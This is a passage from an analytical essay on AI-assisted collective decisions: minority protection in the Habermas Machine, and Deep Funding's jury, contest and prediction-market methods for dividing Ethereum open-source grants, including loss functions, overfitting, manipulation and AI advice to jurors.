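
The head player was also protected because the group needed their contributions. In the most unequal games, this player received 10 of the group's 16 coins each round. The rational rule paid mainly the poorer players, so the head player soon stopped contributing and everyone earned less. Most people then voted against that rule. A minority that has nothing the majority needs would not have this protection.

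Koster and colleagues also suggest adding protections for particular groups to the training objective, much as laws protect minorities, but did not test this. They stress that people should decide whether to adopt any rule the system designs, which leaves the protection of minorities to the institutions that make the decision.

The Habermas Machine's voting rule does not protect minorities by itself either. In the earlier example where 60% of judges rank A first and 40% rank it last, the Schulze method picks A, while the Borda rule picks B. Tessler and colleagues see it as an advantage that the voting rule can be changed, because designers could give minorities more influence.

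In the experiments, minorities gained influence mainly through their criticisms. The researchers used a language model to place opinions and statements on a scale between the two sides of each question. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

This measures the position of the text, not how satisfied the minority was. Outside readers saw no clear difference between the machine's first statements and those of human mediators in whether they included the minority's view. Members' own opinions also moved towards the majority more often than away from it. In discussions that began with a disagreement, the majority grew in 29–32% and the minority in 20–26%.

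The choice of drafts matters as much as the vote, because no voting rule can select a compromise that the minority could accept if the language model never writes one. The system excluded exact duplicates but did nothing else to ensure that its drafts covered the range of opinions in the group.

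## Dividing open-source funding with AI models and a small jury

Participants using the Habermas Machine could choose only among statements that one team's language model had written. A method from open-source funding lets anyone submit candidate answers. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed it in February 2025 and called it *distilled human judgement*. He intended it for problems with far more questions than a jury could answer, such as how much credit each of several thousand software projects deserves for Ethereum's success.

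1. Anyone may submit numerical answers to all the questions, usually with the help of an AI model.
2. A jury answers a small sample of the questions with care.
3. An algorithm finds the mixture of submissions that best fits the jury's answers, and that mixture then answers every question.

As in RLHF, a few human judgments are used to decide many cases that nobody judged. An RLHF developer trains models on the judgments, but here the organiser uses them to select among models that outsiders have built. The organiser doesn't need to train anything or know how the models work, so a submission could be a list that somebody typed by hand. In practice the difference is smaller, because contestants who can see some of the jury's answers train their own models on them.

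The method also resembles futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal for government by prediction market. Traders bet on how a measured outcome, such as national income, would turn out under each policy, and the government adopts the policy with the best forecast. In distilled human judgement, the models predict what a jury would say. No later measurement checks the jury's answers against outcomes, so an error that the jurors share goes uncorrected.

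*distilled human judgment reifying ai alignment*, an appeal for model builders, presents the method as a kind of AI alignment because only models that predict their operators' decisions gain any influence. That description is generous, since a model can predict a jury well on the sampled questions and still give answers to the others that don't serve the jury's aims.

### Scoring with multipliers

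Deep Funding, the main application so far, divides money among open-source projects that Ethereum relies on. A juror sees two projects, picks the more valuable one, and adds a *multiplier*, the number of times more valuable it is. If the juror says that B deserves m times as much credit as A, a submission with weights w incurs a penalty of

(ln(w_B/w_A) − ln m)²

Suppose the juror says 4 times and the submission implies 2 times. The penalty is (ln 2 − ln 4)², or about 0.48. A submission that implies 8 times incurs the same penalty, because on a logarithmic scale 2 and 8 are equally far from 4. If the algorithm averages the two submissions' logarithms, it gets exactly 4 and no penalty, so a mixture can have a lower penalty than either submission alone.

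Multipliers show how strongly jurors prefer one option to another, which plain comparisons leave out. If every juror only picked B over A, a Bradley–Terry fit would push the two scores apart without limit, but if every juror says that B is twice as valuable as A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln 2.

The squared penalty also rewards exaggeration, because it is smallest at the average of the jurors' logarithms. Suppose three jurors say that A is worth twice as much as B, and a fourth says that B is worth 999 times as much as A. The best fit then values B at 3.3 times as much as A, even though three of the four jurors valued A more.

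For the later version of the mechanism, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, in *Deep Funding*, replace the squared penalty with the Huber loss. For an error u in the logarithm it is

u²/2 if |u| ≤ δ, and δ(|u| − δ/2) otherwise

The loss grows linearly beyond the threshold δ, so an extreme answer affects the fit no more than a moderately large one. With δ = 1, the best fit in the example puts A ahead by 1.4 to 1. The fourth juror still influences the result but no longer outweighs the other three.

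### Following money through the graph

Software projects build on other projects, so Deep Funding passes part of each grant on to those other projects. The organisers' status report, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, describes three kinds of weight. The first sets each *seed project*'s share of the whole fund. The second, *originality*, is the fraction of that share the project keeps. The third divides the remainder among the project's dependencies, meaning the outside code it uses.

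A library that several seed projects use receives money through each of them. In the table below, money from a $350,000 fund reaches one library through two projects. The first project's grant and originality come from the status report's example, and the other figures are invented.

| | First project | Second project |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the fund | 10% ($35,000) | 4% ($14,000) |
| Originality | 80% | 50% |
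| Passed to dependencies | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Library's share of that | 50% | 25% |
| Library receives | $3,500 | $1,750 |

The library gets $5,250 in total, or 1.5% of the fund. A mistake in one project's originality score also changes how much money reaches the projects it depends on. If the second project's originality should be 75%, for example, it should pass on only $3,500, and the library has received twice the correct amount from that project.

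### What the jurors said

Between December 2024 and the end of March 2025, 51 jurors cast 611 votes. Of these, 402 compared 35 projects that matter to Ethereum directly, such as programming languages and the client programs that run the network. The other 209 compared pieces of general software that those projects depend on.

Sixty pairs in the first group received exactly two votes, and the two jurors chose the same project in 63% of them. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 74%. In the second group, 28 pairs received exactly two votes, and the jurors agreed on 89% of them. The second task was easier because the software was more diverse, ranging from critical libraries to minor scripting tools. Jurors who took longer between votes did not give noticeably better answers, although this time is a crude measure of how long they thought.

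Allan Niemerg, who later built a new voting app for the jury, gives other figures in *Lessons from Building Verdict*. He counts about 650 comparisons from 45 jurors over roughly nine months, and says jurors disagreed about which project was better 40% of the time. This is close to the 37% in the earlier votes on similar projects.

The larger total has fewer jurors, so the two totals can't come from one list that grew. The most likely explanation is that Niemerg's covers a longer period but leaves out the votes on dependencies. Two further totals come from the trial run of late 2025, which compared 45 projects. The GG24 status report gives 700 comparisons, but when a reader could find only 407, an organiser replied that the public file had 628. Of those, 407 were used for training and public scoring, and the rest decided the final ranking. The organisers were holding back more comparisons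 for a later contest.

Niemerg also found that the median multiplier was 5, while the median ratio between projects was 1.8 in the weights that best fitted all the comparisons. He concludes that jurors overstated differences by a factor of about three. One juror rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. Solidity received roughly a quarter of the money in the fit to all the data, and the app gave the juror no way to foresee this.

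Disagreement alone could explain most of the gap between 5 and 1.8. Two jurors disagree 40% of the time if each has a 72% chance of picking the more popular project. If every juror says "5 times", the average of their logarithms is (0.72 − 0.28) × ln 5, which corresponds to a ratio of about 2, even if they are all sincere. It therefore remains unclear whether jurors exaggerate, which matters for any plan to correct their multipliers.

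### From contests to a market

The *deep funding visual guide* from Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source work, sets out the plan for the first pilot. Software projects would receive $170,000, divided according to the winning models' weights. Another $40,000 would go to the models that best matched the jury, and $40,000 to interesting open-source submissions. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, the organisers announced a $30,000 prize pool for the 2025 contest, plus $20,000 for people who improved the contest's design.

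A related contest in the spring of 2025 had no jury. Its entrants predicted how GG23, a Gitcoin round that depended on community donations, would divide $1.5 million. According to the *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*, entrants submitted 11 models within the 36 hours allowed and competed for $10,000. David Gasquez won with a root mean squared error of 0.016, against 0.018 for third place and 0.034 for last. The best models relied on facts such as how many contributors a project had attracted in past rounds and how much each had given.

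The organisers compare these errors with about 0.04 for random guessing, which is a weak baseline. They do not report the error from splitting the money equally, or from giving each returning project its share from the previous round, so it is unclear how much the modelling added.

The trial run in late 2025 tested a contest and a prediction market on the same jury data. The contest drew 30 entries, and the organisers used the winner's weights to divide money among the 45 projects. The status report does not give the amount, and elsewhere it describes the next round as the first to distribute money through Deep Funding. The winner's weights came from a single model rather than from Buterin's best-fitting mixture of models.

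Traders in the market bet more than $10,000 on their predictions. Five of the ten model builders who received a trading subsidy made a profit, and three made a small loss. The organisers supplied about $44,000 so that traders always had someone to trade with, and got back about $38,000. They regard the $6,000 difference as the price of the information.

Yeung and her co-authors preferred a market to a contest for several reasons. In a contest, a builder can enter many slightly different models and win a prize with whichever happens to fit. Contestants must also weigh every project, including those they know nothing about. In a market, they can limit their bets to projects they have an opinion about, and bigger bets move the price further.

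In the market for seed projects, a trader can exchange a dollar for a complete set of tokens, one per project. When the jury's results arrive, each token pays according to its project's weight, so the token for a project with 3% of the credit pays 3 cents. A trader who expects that project to get 5% will buy its token at 3 cents and push the price up. The final prices add up to a dollar and serve as the funding shares.

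The markets for originality and dependencies also let a small jury cover many questions. A bet counts only if the jury evaluates the project it concerns. Nobody knows in advance which projects the jury will evaluate, so traders have a reason to price all of them.

Yeung and colleagues also expect the market to remove noise from the jury's scores. Traders cannot predict a juror's random errors, so the price should settle at the average score a project would get over many juries. They argue that the same applies to bias if traders do not know who the jurors are. This second argument is weaker, because anyone who can predict a bias that jurors share earns money by building it into the price, and entrants in the later contests studied the published judgments closely to learn what jurors tend to favour.

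### The GG24 round

Gitcoin's next round, GG24, set aside $350,000 for Deep Funding. The organisers carried over 44 projects from the trial and gathered 201 new candidates. One contestant's model, which had won the trial, picked 80 of the new candidates, and manual checks cut them to 53. The organisers then added Deep Funding's own code, bringing the total to 98. The contestant's model also supplied the market's opening prices.

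Niemerg built the new app, Verdict, between October and December 2025. Jurors choose the three projects they consider most valuable, receive seven others at random, and then make ten comparisons and three judgments of originality. According to the status report, each question takes 2 to 20 minutes, so the full set could take from about half an hour to more than four hours.

Verdict opened to the public in December 2025, and Buterin and the Ethereum Foundation both shared the announcement. About 50 people logged in and roughly 20 finished. Most of the data came from people the organisers knew and had messaged personally. Nearly all the judgments on dependencies came from sessions in which Devansh Mehta, who led the programme, met with a project's maintainers in person or on a call. Niemerg concludes that lack of motivation held the project back more than the interface did.

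The incentives support that conclusion. Model builders could win prizes and trading profits, but according to the status report, evaluators "currently have no incentive to submit judgments beyond social recognition". The report counted about 200 comparisons of seed projects, 240 judgments on dependencies and 50 on originality. Traders had bet only $1,500.

Separate contests ran alongside the market, with $10,000 in prizes for the write-ups that entrants posted in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*. When the contest on seed projects closed on 19 June 2026, entrants were still waiting for a final ranking. The organisers planned to settle the market and fix the grants only after the following round, GG25, so it was not yet known whether recipients of the $350,000 would accept the result.

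### Too few judgments

Entrants in the seed-project contest could see 171 comparisons, which covered 59 of the 98 projects. A rule of thumb from the theory of paired comparisons is that n projects need about n log n comparisons, which is about 240 for 59 projects and 450 for 98. The trial run had many more comparisons per project, with 628 for 45 projects. Multipliers carry more information than plain choices, but they are noisy.

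A rough calculation shows how noisy the scores are. If GG24's jurors disagree as often as the trial's did and typically answer "5 times", the logarithm of a single answer has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Each of the 59 projects appeared in about six comparisons, so its score has a standard error of about 0.6 even if the other projects' scores are known exactly. That is a factor of 1.8 in either direction, as large as the typical difference between two projects in the trial.

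Models can help by drawing on other evidence. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, Limonada fitted the available comparisons with a Huber loss and estimated the remaining projects from their characteristics and their place in Ethereum. Another entrant, David, turned a short description of each project into an embedding, learned from the comparisons which descriptions jurors favour, and scored all 98 projects that way. This is close to training a reward model, except that a contestant does the training instead of the developer.

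### Overfitting to the jury

In June 2026 the organisers published the jury's weights for 50 of the 98 projects. The public leaderboard then stopped measuring anything useful, because entrants could copy those weights. An entrant called Achankun, who concludes in the same thread as Limonada that "the best model is the jury itself", describes reducing the error from 0.43 to 0.26 over three months of adjustments. Achankun then copied the published weights, gave the other 48 projects almost nothing, and reached first place with an error of about 0.00000000005.

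This entry would divide the money poorly. Ash, another contestant, estimated that 39 of the neglected projects together deserved between 19% and 25% of the total. If that is right, Achankun's weights would send at least about a fifth of the fund to the wrong projects. A third entrant scored almost as well on the leaderboard while giving the 48 projects substantial shares, so the public score did not depend on how a model treated them.

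The organisers defend against this by holding back some jury data for the final ranking. This should work if the hidden data cover other projects. It would work less well if they mostly contain more votes on the same 50 projects, because copying the public weights would still earn a good score.

The contest on dependencies shows how much accuracy a model can lose on a new project. Entrants had to divide credit among 3,677 dependencies of 83 projects, but could see the jury's weights for only three projects, with 162 dependencies between them. One entrant, posting in the thread *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, trained a model on these weights. Its average error was 0.0029 when it had been trained on other dependencies of the same project, and 0.0151 when the whole project was new to it. The average weight was only 0.0185, so most of the model's apparent accuracy did not carry over to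 new projects, which made up 80 of the 83 in the contest.

In the 2025 contest, the contestant duemelin wrote in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* that overfitting was the biggest risk with such noisy data, and chose to add no outside features. That protects against fitting chance variation in the jury's answers, but leaves a model with little basis for predictions where the jury has given no answers.

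### Models and traders with something to gain

Contributors may also want to steer the money. In another case of Goodhart's law, a model builder could submit sensible weights for almost every dependency but inflate the weight of one that a friend maintains. If the jury examined only three of the 83 projects, chosen at random, it would examine the affected project less than 4% of the time. Mixing many submissions would dilute the inflated weight, but if the contest adopted the winner's list unchanged, the friend would receive the full inflated share.

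The organisers expect the market to deter this. A project that buys its own tokens above their likely value loses money when the jury's results arrive, and other traders profit by betting against it. According to the status report, attempts at manipulation therefore strengthen the mechanism.

The report's own example suggests that a project could still profit from buying its own tokens when trading is thin. In the example, a project buys tokens until the market price implies 100% originality, when the jury would say 80%. Each token cost at most a dollar and pays 80 cents, so the project loses at most 20 cents on each. Suppose the project is go-ethereum, one of the main client programs, whose market share at the time of the report was 3.1%, or about $10,850. Keeping the whole grant instead of 80% of it is worth $2,170. The project therefore gains if it can move the price by buying fewer than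 10,850 tokens. Model builders had so far traded only $1,500 across all three markets.

Traders who bet against the project can win only what it loses, so they have little reason to look for cheap manipulation. More liquidity would make manipulation more expensive, but the organisers concede that with too much liquidity, prices hardly move and the opening weights determine the result. They suggest looking for a market design in which the final weights depend less on liquidity.

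Gitcoin states that an evaluator's judgment may override the market if organisers suspect manipulation or prices are very volatile. A committee of Mehta and two people from the Dev Tools Guild also decides which jurors' comparisons count, based on how well the jurors explain their reasons. The guild's projects were among those carried over from the trial. The status report calls the committee a stopgap, acknowledges that it has a lot of power, and asks for better designs.

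To address the shortage of jurors, Niemerg proposes that a project should receive money only if somebody associated with it completes the evaluation. This could bring in nearly a hundred knowledgeable jurors, but it would also give most of the votes to people with a grant at stake, and the system gives large multipliers more weight than small ones. Barring jurors from judging their own projects would not be enough, because they could still mark down close rivals.

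### AI advice to the jurors

Verdict shows jurors an AI-written summary of each project and, for each comparison, an AI model's choice, multiplier and reasons. Few people know all 98 projects, and jurors praised the summaries more than any other feature. But the jurors' answers are then used to grade AI models, some of which draw on the same sources as the advice.

The advice starts from weights computed by Gasquez, the winner of the GG23 contest. The language model that wrote the summaries received each project's rank in this list and examples of how to describe projects at different ranks. A second prompt gave the model the ratio implied by the list and told it to disagree less than 10% of the time. Niemerg added this anchor because language models that imitated individual jurors tended to favour the first option and to answer with round multipliers such as 5, which is also the human jurors'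 median. The anchor makes the advice more consistent, but it also means that the summaries and the recommendation shown to a juror mostly reflect the same list.

If jurors drift towards the advice, models whose output resembles that list will appear more accurate. Jurors will also agree with each other more, which could be mistaken for better judgment.

The influence may be stronger for dependencies, where maintainers see a table that AI has already filled in and correct the entries they disagree with. Niemerg reports that they typically changed perhaps four to seven entries. Anas, a contestant, treated the pre-filled weights as the strongest available predictor because most jurors would probably edit only a few values. In the model with the two error rates above, a dependency's rank in the pre-filled list accounted for 60% of the predictive gain.

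Maintainers still changed the weights in the table. On the three projects with public results, Anas found a total absolute difference of 1.037 between the pre-filled weights and the jury's, which means the maintainers moved about a sixth of each project's credit on average. One maintainer argued for much more weight on software that would matter in upcoming work the AI had no information about.

Niemerg describes the suggestions as an anchor for calibration, meaning an informed view that jurors can accept or reject. This is a reasonable response to the problem of wild multipliers, and the pre-filled table spares maintainers from comparing as many as 70 dependencies in pairs. But neither benefit shows how much the suggestions change jurors' answers. The organisers could measure this by hiding the suggestions from a random half of jurors and comparing the two groups' answers. They could also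 grade models only against the answers of jurors who saw no suggestions.

### Comparison with simpler methods

The obvious alternative to a contest or market is to fit weights directly to the jury's comparisons. Ash did this for the 59 projects that had comparisons and matched the jury's published weights almost exactly. This is expected, because the organisers compute those weights in nearly the same way. Contestants' models can therefore add something only where the jury made no comparisons or where its comparisons are too noisy to trust.

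For those cases, a fair test would check several lists of weights against comparisons made by new jurors who had seen no AI suggestions. The lists should include an equal split, the direct fit with some shrinkage towards equality, the market's prices and the best contest entries. If the market and the models do not clearly beat the equal split and the direct fit, their cost is hard to justify.

In an early test, the market prices that will divide the $350,000 did not predict the jury's weights especially well. Before those weights became public, Ash submitted the prices as an entry and got an error of 0.39, which corresponds to misallocating about 19% of the money by the jury's standard. The best entries from Ash and Achankun at that stage had errors of about 0.25, but both contestants had tuned their models on leaderboard feedback, which makes the models look more accurate than they are.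 With so few trades, the prices probably reflected the opening weights more than anyone's bets.

One entrant ranked the projects by PageRank on the dependency graph, which favours software that many other projects use. This ranking was slightly negatively correlated with the jury's weights (−0.13). Jurors gave the most weight to the client programs and technical specifications, which hardly any software depends on, and only moderate weight to a cryptography library that 26 of the other projects use. The jury's weights therefore reflect something that a simple count of dependent projects misses. The jury could still be wrong, since one purpose of Deep Funding was to find money for dependencies that people overlook.

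The organisers could also use the overhead budget to pay jurors. Gitcoin budgeted $25,000 for the company that runs the contests. At $50 each, that would pay for 500 comparisons, about as many as all the judgments of any kind that the round had collected by the time of the status report. Paying jurors might attract people who answer carelessly for the fee, so this would also need a trial.

Even a method that predicted new jurors' choices perfectly would only reproduce their opinions, and those jurors disagree with one another nearly 40% of the time on similar projects. Testing whether the money did more good would require following the projects afterwards. Organisers could randomly assign comparable groups of projects to one of two methods for setting grants, then check a year or two later how quickly maintainers fixed security flaws and whether the projects still had maintainers. With 98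 projects and grants of a few thousand dollars each, only a large difference would show up in a single round.
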